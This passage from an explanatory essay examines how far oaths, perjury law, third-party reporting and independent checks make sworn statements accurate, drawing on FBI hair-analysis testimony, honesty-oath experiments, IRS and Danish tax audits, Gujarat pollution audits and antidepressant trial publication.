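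Also, "erroneous" in the review means only that a statement went beyond the science. The reviewers did not determine whose hair it was, so testimony could count as erroneous even when the defendant was guilty and the hair at the scene was theirs. As Cole and colleagues point out, a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of wrong matches from 0% to 100%.

DNA testing is a better measure of how often the matches themselves were wrong. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle compared examiners' conclusions with DNA results for hairs from FBI casework. Of 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person, DNA showed that 9 (11%) came from somebody else.

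Testimony that the reviewers scored as "appropriate" could also mislead. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, an expert said that a hair from Avery's shirt was "similar" to and "consistent" with the victim's, but conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another. Avery was innocent of that crime. The expert's statement was probably true, but a juror could easily have taken it as strong evidence. Like Bronston's answers about his bank accounts, the statement would not have counted as an error.

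Cole and colleagues found that such cautious wording appeared in more wrongful convictions than outright overstatement did, so correcting every false statement would not have made hair evidence safe. The finding doesn't mean that cautious wording was more persuasive, because most of the wrongful convictions involved state and local examiners, who used it more often.

The review covers one discredited technique, mostly in one laboratory's trials from before 2000, and only cases in which the hair evidence counted against someone who was then convicted. Its error rate is therefore very weak evidence about testimony in general, since a witness who describes a car accident, for example, doesn't rely on a method whose accuracy nobody has measured.

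### Why the oath did not prevent the errors

Perjury law punishes *lies*, which are statements the speaker believes to be false, but not *sincere errors*, which are false statements the speaker believes. An oath may remind witnesses to be honest, but it can't correct a false belief that their whole profession shares.

Most of the examiners were probably sincere, because they were following their laboratory's normal practice. FBI hair examiners had no written standards for testimony until 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015). In The Independent's *FBI Lab's woes cast a growing shadow*, former heads of the hair unit acknowledge that examiners should have been trained to present their findings accurately. Two of them also say that nobody had properly taught them to answer a juror's obvious question about how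 often hairs from different people seem to match. The FBI taught the same practices to hundreds of state and local examiners in two-week courses.

Sincerity is not a complete excuse, however, because the examiners' managers had received warnings. At a conference the FBI hosted in 1985, its more senior representatives accepted that hair comparison could not identify a unique individual. The forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained that experts wrote modest reports and then told juries that in thousands of comparisons they had never seen two people's hair look alike. A committee proposed better wording, some of which the FBI would now reject, but the FBI adopted no formal guidance. Ten years later, at O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the judge had to stop an FBI examiner from using the word "match".

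An examiner who knew of these warnings and ignored them might count as reckless. Recklessness can be enough to make a company liable for securities fraud over a false press release about its sales, but it is not enough to convict an expert witness of perjury, even in a murder trial.

The same examiners also wrote laboratory reports, generally without swearing to them, which allows a rough comparison of their sworn and unsworn work. The reviewers found errors in 93% of transcripts but only 50% of 1,729 reports, the opposite of what we would expect if the oath had made examiners more careful. Cole and colleagues think the examiners most plausibly wanted to help win the trial, perhaps under pressure from prosecutors or from hostile questioning.

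They also mention a more mundane explanation, which is that testimony is longer. In the calculation above, a report with 26 claims and the same 2.6% error rate would have a 50% chance of containing an error, so the gap could arise even if the examiners were equally careless in both settings. The reports may also have come largely from cases that ended in guilty pleas, which could differ from cases that went to trial. The comparison gives no sign that the oath improved accuracy, but it can't show that testifying in court reduced it.

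State and local examiners swore much the same oath as the FBI's. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to exoneration cases in which these examiners had linked a hair to the defendant, and found erroneous testimony in 39%, compared with the FBI's 93%. Since the legal exposure was similar, much of the difference may come from the culture of the FBI's laboratory. But the true difference is probably smaller, because Cole and colleagues lacked complete transcripts for about 70% of their cases and may have missed errors. They also found that FBI examiners had testified appropriately more often in exoneration cases than in the FBI's review.

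Some false testimony about hair is much harder to explain as a sincere error. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* describes a case in which the director of a Georgia state crime laboratory swore that he had examined a hair from the body of a murdered child. He told the jury that it could have come from only about 120 of the county's 60,000 Black residents, including the defendant, Gary Nelson. But he had never examined the hair. The FBI had done so at his request and reported that it was unsuitable for comparison. Nelson spent 11 years on death row before the state's highest court overturned his conviction. Anyone would know whether they had examined a hair, so the threat of a perjury charge should deter this kind of false statement.

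Nelson's lawyers exposed the testimony by finding the FBI's report, which the prosecution had withheld. In the cases that led to the FBI's review, DNA tests made it possible to check the testimony.

### Convictions already known to be wrong

The National Registry of Exonerations, which published the study by Cole and colleagues, lists more than 3,500 American convictions overturned since 1989 because of new evidence of innocence, and records what contributed to each. Perjury or a false accusation contributed to more than 60% of them. Mistaken identification by a witness and false or misleading forensic evidence each contributed to between a quarter and a third. The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several of these factors.

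The Registry contains only convictions already known to be wrong, so these figures don't show how often witnesses lie, although people sometimes quote them as if they did. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 convictions are wrongful and that perjury contributed to 60 of those 100. If no witness lied in the other 9,900 cases, perjury occurred in 0.6% of all cases. If witnesses lied in a tenth of those 9,900, it occurred in 10.5%. The Registry's figure would be 60% either way.

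The ranking of causes also depends on how the errors are discovered. DNA testing is most useful when a stranger has left biological material at the scene, as in many rapes, and in such cases the victim may sincerely identify the wrong man. Mistaken identification is therefore the most common factor in convictions overturned by DNA tests, contributing to well over half. It is much less common in the Registry as a whole, which includes many murder and drug cases in which somebody invented the accusation. Hair evidence played a part in 74 of the first 329 DNA exonerations (22%), according to the Innocence Project.

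The Registry's category of perjury or false accusation includes unsworn accusations, such as false statements to the police. Its forensic category also depends on difficult judgments. Cole and colleagues began their study after noticing that the Registry's staff had been inconsistent in classifying "consistent with" testimony, which is often true but misleading.

Still, the Registry shows that sworn testimony can be false on a large scale, through both lies and honest mistakes. Lies contributed to more of the known wrongful convictions than honest misidentification did. The penalties for perjury didn't stop every witness from lying, though nobody can count the witnesses they did deter.

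### The chance of a perjury charge

The deterrent may be weak partly because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. Counts from Syracuse University for fiscal year 2026 imply about three federal prosecutions a year under the general perjury statute and four under the statute on false declarations in court. If 20,000 people a year testify in federal court and 5% of them tell a material lie, seven prosecutions would give each of the 1,000 liars a 0.7% chance of facing a charge. Even if every charge led to the maximum sentence of five years, the average penalty for a lie would be about 13 days in prison.

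The numbers of witnesses and liars are invented, and most American trials are in state courts. Prosecutors can also punish a lying witness in other ways, such as by charging obstruction of justice or seeking a longer sentence for a defendant who lied at trial. But the true number of liars would have to be very small for the average penalty to be severe.

Charges may be rare partly because perjury is hard to prove and because prosecutors are reluctant to charge witnesses who testified for their own side. Civil liability adds little deterrence. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a convicted defendant cannot use the main federal civil rights statute to sue a police officer for damages over perjured testimony at trial. Investors have a financial reason to sue a company that misstates its revenue, but often no one has both the motive and the legal right to sue a lying witness.

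### Oaths without a penalty

If punishment is so unlikely, an oath may work mainly through the witness's conscience. Laboratory experiments can measure that effect separately because participants who break an oath face no legal penalty. Under the simple model of when a lie is worthwhile, an oath without a penalty can reduce lying only by making the lie feel worse.

*Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) used a two-player game. A computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver chose a number, and both players' payments depended on whether it matched the roll. Only the sender knew which outcome paid more. Each sender played four rounds with different partners and different payments, so a successful lie could help or hurt either player.

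Before entering the laboratory, half the senders received a form on which they could swear on their honor to tell the truth throughout the experiment. They didn't have to sign, but 115 of 120 did. The instructions also varied. One version never mentioned lying, while the other stated explicitly that sending a wrong number was a lie. Each of the four groups had 60 senders. The table gives the share who lied in each round:

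| Effect of a successful lie on sender and receiver | Neutral wording, no oath | Neutral wording, oath | Explicit wording, no oath | Explicit wording, oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gains 1, receiver loses 5 | 41.7% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 16.7% |
| Both gain 10 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Sender loses 5, receiver gains 10 | 13.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Both lose 10 | 13.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
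| All rounds | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.4% | 17.1% |

The study's summary reports that falsehoods fell by 50%, but this drop, from 34.2% to 17.1%, combines the effect of the oath with that of the explicit wording. Under the explicit wording, the oath itself reduced lying by a third, from 25.4% to 17.1%. Under the neutral wording, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

In this study, the oath reduced lying by 8.3 percentage points with one wording and 3.8 with the other. The difference of 4.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 5.7, so it is weak evidence that an oath works only when people recognize that they are lying. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a study needs about 380 independent decisions per group to reliably detect a fall from 25.4% to 17.1%, and this one had 240 decisions from 60 people. When the researchers ran versions in which each person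 made only one decision, the oath did reduce lying under the neutral wording.

Response times suggest that even senders given the neutral instructions knew when they were lying. The median liar took 31 seconds without an oath and 37 seconds under oath, while truthful senders took equally long either way.

### Lying less without taking more care

Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, tested an honesty oath in an online labor market. They asked 1,366 workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head reported. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but honest workers would have averaged about five heads. Workers who had not taken an oath reported 6.33 on average, and those who had clicked "yes" to the oath reported 6.06, which reduced the exaggeration by about a fifth. The share claiming ten heads out of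 ten, a result honest flipping would produce about once in a thousand attempts, fell from 17.8% to 12.9%.

The researchers also timed the workers. About 42% of those who took no oath answered in less than 30 seconds, too fast to flip a coin ten times and count the heads. So did 40% of those who had sworn to be truthful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The oath reduced the most blatant lies but didn't get more people to do the work that a truthful answer required. This is a serious limitation for someone choosing text by its accuracy, because many false statements come from writers who never checked.

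Oaths also seem to have less effect on the most determined liars. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), participants declared income they had earned in a laboratory and paid tax on what they declared. Fewer people told partial lies under oath, but the number of chronic liars didn't change.

### Which oaths work best

In the largest test, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tried 21 oaths on 21,500 people in the United States and Britain. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, from a co-author's business school, describes the results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they reported. On average, an oath raised the share of income reported by 3.9 percentage points. The most effective oath, which specifically mentioned reporting income from the task correctly, raised it by 8.5 points.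 Appeals to morality or social responsibility had surprisingly little effect.

A courtroom oath to tell the whole truth is closer to a general appeal than to the oath that worked best in this test. The certificates that executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley are more specific, since they name a particular report and state what must be true of it. If the results carry over, this wording may affect honesty regardless of the threat of prison, although nobody has tested this on executives.

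*Committed Dishonesty*, a review of earlier experiments by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, found a similarly small effect. Across 226 results from 91 articles, with nearly 41,000 participants, oaths and pledges increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations. There were signs that researchers had published successful experiments more readily than failures, so the true effect may be smaller. The review counted only intentional deception as dishonesty, so someone who sincerely misjudges how long it takes to cycle to the station would not count as dishonest.

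The same review found that commitment to other people or to a group made participants 0.22 standard deviations less honest. This may help explain why FBI examiners who worked closely with prosecutors overstated their evidence under oath, if some of them knew they were doing so.

Kingsuwankul (2025), in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, tested oaths on 712 people in groups of three. Each group watched the same video of a die roll and chatted online for up to five minutes, then each member reported the number. Higher numbers generally paid more. Without an oath, more than 90% lied. A compulsory oath reduced lying by nearly 20 percentage points when each person's pay depended only on their own report. It had only a marginal effect when all three had to report the same number to earn anything, so that an honest member could cost the others money. Under both payment rules, a voluntary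 oath reduced lying by nearly 20 percentage points more than a compulsory one.

This is somewhat discouraging for courts, where witnesses must swear or affirm before they testify and may feel loyal to one side. But in a controlled experiment published in April 2026, participants played eyewitnesses and had an incentive to lie, and those who took a solemn oath were significantly less likely to deceive.

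### A finding that did not survive

For several years the best-known result in this field was that signing a form at the top, before filling it in, makes people more honest than signing at the bottom. Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported this in 2012. Their most impressive evidence came from a car insurer that asked customers to state their mileage. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more than those who signed last, which suggested greater honesty because higher mileage can raise the premium.

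In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that six new experiments had failed to find the effect. The following year the research-methods blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas most real drivers cover moderate distances and few cover extreme ones. The journal retracted the original study in September 2021.

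The retraction removes the evidence for one easy way to get people to fill in forms more honestly, but it doesn't affect the experiments that compare an oath with no oath. Zickfeld's test of 21 oaths included a related comparison between an oath taken immediately before people reported their income and one taken before they started earning it. The later oath worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

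### Commitment and liability

All of these experiments measure the effect of commitment rather than legal liability. They suggest that a promise alone slightly reduces deliberate lying, so some of a sworn document's accuracy may come from the promise and not the threat of prison.

The size of that effect in real cases is uncertain because the experiments involve very little money. The online workers could gain at most a dollar by lying, whereas a defendant may avoid decades in prison. Zickfeld and colleagues cite evidence that people lie more when they have more to gain, so an oath that prevents lying for small sums may not prevent it when the stakes are higher. To separate the effects of commitment and liability, researchers would need an experiment with four groups: one that swears an oath, one that risks a fine for lying, one that does both and one that does neither. The task would also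 have to be one that people can get wrong by accident, to show whether the fine makes participants check their answers or only discourages them from lying.

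## Tax returns and pollution audits

American tax returns come close to separating the effect of legal liability from the effect of outside checking, because the same liability covers every line but independent evidence exists for only some. Taxpayers sign once, under penalty of perjury, for the whole return. Anyone who wilfully signs a false return risks up to three years in prison, whether the false figure is a salary or the profit of a plumbing business. If signing makes people slightly more honest, as the oath experiments suggest, it should do so for both figures.

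The difference arises because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already has records of some income but not all of it. Employers report each worker's wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, so a worker who understates a salary contradicts a document the agency already has. Banks also report the interest they pay. Some business customers report what they pay a plumber, but households usually don't, and nobody else reports the plumber's expenses.

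### Misreporting by type of income

The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) puts misreporting at 1% for wages and 55% for the income of non-farm sole proprietors, who own unincorporated businesses by themselves. The IRS groups income by how much of it other people report:

| Reporting by employers, banks and others | Examples | Net misreporting percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with tax withheld | Wages and salaries | 1% |
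| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, royalties | 55% |

To calculate the *net misreporting percentage*, the IRS adds up the income that taxpayers understated, subtracts what they overstated, and divides by the total they should have reported, counting losses as positive numbers in that total. Say three business owners should have reported profits of $50,000 and $30,000 and a loss of $20,000. They report profits of $30,000 and $32,000 and a loss of $27,000. The understatements come to $27,000 and the overstatement to $2,000, so the net misreporting percentage is $25,000 / $100,000, or 25%. But all three figures are false, so the claim error rate, which counts claims rather than dollars, is 100%.

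GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives figures closer to a claim error rate. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. An estimated 21.5 million taxpayers a year had income from a sole proprietorship in 2014 and 2015. 28% of them reported it correctly, about 65% understated it by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% overstated it by an average of $3,500. More than 70% of these figures were therefore wrong, which is a high error rate for statements made under penalty of perjury. The estimate for newspaper stories is 1% to 2.6% of claims, but the comparison is unfair to the business owners, because a year's profit combines many sales and expenses, and a mistake in any of them makes the total wrong.

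### How random audits produce these figures

Estimates based on ordinary tax audits would exaggerate misreporting because the IRS chooses returns that look suspicious. For its National Research Program, the agency instead selects returns at random from each of several groups of taxpayers. Congressional Research Service (2023) puts the sample at about 13,000 taxpayers. Examiners work out what each person should have reported, even if nothing on the return looks wrong.

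Examiners also miss things, some more than others, so the IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. Suppose two examiners audit similar sets of small businesses, and one finds an average of $10,000 in hidden income while the other finds $6,000. After allowing for differences between the businesses, the IRS treats most of the gap as income the second examiner missed. The method generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income.

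This adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. For sole proprietors, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies that even a thorough audit detects only about 43% of the missing tax. That is not much higher than the one-third detection rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud.

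IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether the method finds too much or too little. It can't detect anything that every examiner misses. In a trial on returns with more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different problems than the program's usual examiners did. The method may also multiply examiners' false accusations. Officials say the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so it can't easily test the method by sending a second examiner.

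The contrast between wages and business income doesn't depend on the adjustment, though. If business owners should have reported $100 and reported $45, $55 is missing. If examiners found only 43% of that, or about $23, the unadjusted rate would be $23 out of $68 ($45 + $23), or 34%. The calculation is rough because tax doesn't rise exactly in proportion to income, but 34% is still far above the 1% for wages.

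No newer rates exist. The IRS (2024) projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, up from an average of $496 billion in 2014–2016. But according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), such projections assume that people comply at the same rates as before, so they reflect growth in incomes and do not measure changes in honesty. An update was due in fall 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Bell (2026) noted in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that it still had not appeared a year later. Future rates will be less precise because the IRS has cut the random sample to about 4,000 returns a year.

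IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The penalty for perjury hasn't changed, and employers still report wages. If returns are accurate because they are checked, business owners' figures should become less accurate, while wage figures should stay about as accurate as before.

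### Are business owners different?

Checking may not explain these numbers. Business owners may make more honest mistakes, because a plumber has to keep receipts, remember cash jobs and decide how much of the van's mileage was for business, while an employee copies one figure from a form. They may also be less cautious people, and someone who wants to hide income has a reason to become self-employed.

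Complexity certainly causes some of the errors. The IRS attributes a significant amount of misreporting to confusion and carelessness over complicated tax law, though it can't say how much. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or 17% to 44% of the $696 billion that the IRS projected for 2022. The two figures don't cover quite the same conduct, because GAO also simulated evasion in the shadow economy, but the comparison suggests that honest mistakes could account for a large share.

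However, honest mistakes should often go against the taxpayer, and the errors on these returns rarely do. Based on GAO's averages, sole proprietors understated their income by about $189 billion a year and overstated it by about $6 billion. Some of that imbalance could be innocent, since people are more likely to forget a cash job than to report one that never happened, and they search harder for a missing deduction than for missing income. But these habits are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 30 to 1.

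The middle categories also suggest that complexity isn't the whole explanation. Capital gains can be as complicated as a small business's accounts, because the seller has to know what the asset cost years earlier. Yet misreporting in that category is 15%, not 55%. The categories also differ in other ways, including the kinds of people who have each type of income, so the American figures alone can't establish why misreporting rates differ.

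Business owners have more opportunity to cheat because nobody else reports their income, so raising this as an objection mostly restates the explanation.

### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, separated the effect of third-party reporting from that of the threat of an audit. They worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

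The first year's audits found the same pattern as in the United States. People hid only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported, but around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Danish taxpayers have a reputation for honesty, and the study's title asks whether they are unwilling to cheat or unable to. The results suggest that they are unable to. Denmark's overall rate of evasion is low because third parties report most income, even though people hide a lot of the rest.

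The random letters and audits test the effect of threatened punishment more directly. People who received a letter, or who had been audited the year before, declared more self-reported income than those who had not. Neither the letters nor the audits changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. Chance alone decided who received a letter, so business owners' more complex tax affairs or greater appetite for risk can't explain why recipients declared more.

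The letters only made people think a check was more likely. They gave the authority no new evidence about anyone's income and didn't raise the penalty for evasion, so this is good evidence that fear of punishment makes statements more accurate when the writer expects a check. The threat made no difference to reported wages because there was hardly any false reporting left to deter.

The Danish authority also uses third-party reports to fill in much of the return in advance, so a taxpayer who does nothing submits the employer's figure. This prevents honest mistakes as well as lies. The accuracy of the wage figure therefore depends little on the person who signs the return. The employer provided the number and usually has no reason to understate it, since wages are a deductible cost. If an employer pays cash and reports nothing, there is no such check.

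Kleven and colleagues could randomize the threat of an audit but not which income third parties reported. The U.S. Congress has since required third parties to report transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency. To study the effect of third-party reporting, researchers could compare how accurately people report income from these transactions before and after the new reports begin.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

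An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further by randomizing the checking itself. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

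The regulator can cancel the certification of an auditor who files a false report and void that auditor's reports for other factories. Each audit team also has to renew its certification every two years, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator hardly examined the reports, because its staff thought they were too inaccurate to use.

Low fees are evidence that some auditors never took the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

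The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment made these changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
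- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites and repeated the measurements. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

None of this increased the legal penalty for a false report.

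### What the repeat measurements found

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of control factories. They measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods as the auditors, so their readings could serve as the true values. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single disagreement doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But honest auditors' readings should be too high about as often as too low.

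The readings for particles in chimney smoke were the most suspicious. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the control group, auditors put 93% of factories within the limit, and 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Auditors apparently picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention. They even overstated the pollution of some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing an ordinary passing number was cheaper than measuring a low one.

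Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings at control factories were within the limit, compared with 84% of the auditors'. The difference, 29 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures, is the study's estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance. It understates how badly the system failed to catch violations, because it is a share of all readings. Only 44% of readings were truly over the limit, so auditors passed about two thirds of the violations.

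Advance notice may explain part of this gap. Auditors scheduled their visits, while the engineers arrived unannounced, so a factory could have switched on its pollution controls for the day of the audit. The auditor's low reading would then be accurate but unrepresentative. Advance notice wouldn't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or why so many audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

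At the factories with the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some continued. For chimney particles, auditors still placed 39% of these factories in the band just below the limit, while the engineers placed 14% there.

Nine auditing firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories with the new arrangements. Each firm had the same staff, certificates and legal penalties in both places, so better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the result. That objection is the equivalent of the one that business owners differ from wage earners. The comparison of each firm's readings with the engineers' showed a difference in the same direction, but it covered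 fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

### Which change made auditors more honest?

The experiment introduced its changes as a package, so random assignment supports only a conclusion about the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately. They offer some weaker evidence on the parts:

| Change | Why it might help | Evidence of a separate effect |
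|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Factories can't look for a lenient auditor | None |
| Higher flat fee from a central fund | Covers the cost of measuring, and doesn't depend on pleasing the factory | None for the fee as a whole. Extra income alone was not enough, since the same firms still reported less truthfully at control factories |
| Backchecks | Auditors expect someone to notice false readings | Tentative. After a recent backcheck, auditors became more accurate at control factories, though not at the others |
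| Bonus for accuracy | Makes honest measurement more profitable | Moderate. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary) after the bonus, interrupting a steady decline at the same factories. But every auditor of these factories became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed in early 2010 could have contributed.

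The parts probably depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Backchecks would help less if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. In the simple model of when a lie is worthwhile, random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from a false report, and backchecks raise the chance of being caught. The higher fee may also have made the existing penalty harsher, since an auditor who lost certification would lose better-paid work.

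The trial shows that independent measurement and better financial incentives together can make auditors far more truthful without any new legal penalty, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of verification from that of the incentives.

Company auditors in the United States also depend on their clients for fees. The regulator's inspectors review the auditors' work but, unlike Gujarat's engineers, do not repeat the audit. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in all such markets have poor incentives to tell the truth, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Over more than two years, the engineers might also have started to collude with the auditors.

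### Cleaner factories

More truthful reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at factories with the new arrangements was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control factories. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control factories account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11.

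The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and many of them started so far above the limit that even a large cut left them over it. For example, one measure of organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per liter at factories that discharged without further treatment, compared with a limit of 30.

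The regulator's penalties explain why these factories reacted most. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's utilities, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters had risked these penalties before the experiment too, but their auditors' reports had usually given the regulator no reason to impose them.

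## Drug trials as described to regulators and in journals

Drug regulators can judge the reports they receive more easily than Gujarat's pollution regulator can, because companies have to show them the data behind their claims. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States describes its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and usually describes many of them in medical journals too. Researchers can therefore compare two accounts of the same patients.

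### What the FDA sees and what a journal sees

An application for a new kind of drug generally contains a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of data on individual patients and the forms that recorded each case, according to eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the federal regulation on new drug applications. An FDA guideline also calls for a table of all studies and full reports on individual ones. But the guideline accepted a shorter account of effectiveness for studies that didn't support the drug, though it still required full safety reports, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Clinical Guideline on NDA Statistical Section Allows Brief Reports*.

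In its protocol, or plan for the trial, the company also commits in advance to a *primary outcome*, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded, and to a method for analyzing it. For an antidepressant, the outcome might be the change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. Afterwards the company must report that result by that method. FDA statisticians run their own analyses of the raw data, and the agency's reviewers then write an assessment. A company that knowingly lied in its application could also face prosecution under the statute on false statements to the government.

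Authors choose which results to put first in a manuscript, and journal editors can reject it because the trial's result is dull.

### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients in the reviews and searched for a journal article on each trial.

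They used the FDA's verdict on each trial as the standard. A trial was positive if the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome. It was questionable if the drug did not beat the placebo on the primary outcome but did on several others, or if the trial was a "failed" one, such as one in which even an established drug did not beat the placebo.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
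|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%.

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured *effect size*, the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. It was higher in the journals for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

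Unpublished trials account for more of this than distorted articles do. In the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 for trials that reached a journal and 0.15 for those that didn't. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41.

Each drug did beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials. They couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Because they excluded articles that covered several trials at once, some results they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in print.

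### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 and found a weaker form of the same pattern. The drugs had 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half the trials positive, and journals presented all 15 of those as positive.

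| Drug and year of approval | Positive trials | Other trials | Other trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | Effect size in FDA data | Effect size in journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine, 2008 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Vilazodone, 2011 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran, 2013 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Almost identical to journals | Almost identical to FDA |
| Vortioxetine, 2013 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Almost identical to journals | Almost identical to FDA |
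| All four | 15 | 15 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Journals accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 trials of 37, a slightly different count from the 3 of 36 in the original study.) The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that test favors the journals because the FDA approves the doses that did well.

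The 47% average combines very different rates for the newer and earlier drugs. Journals reported all five unsuccessful trials of the two drugs approved in 2013, but only two of the ten for the earlier drugs. A company tends to make one decision about how to publish all its trials of a drug, so the evidence is closer to four independent observations than to 15.

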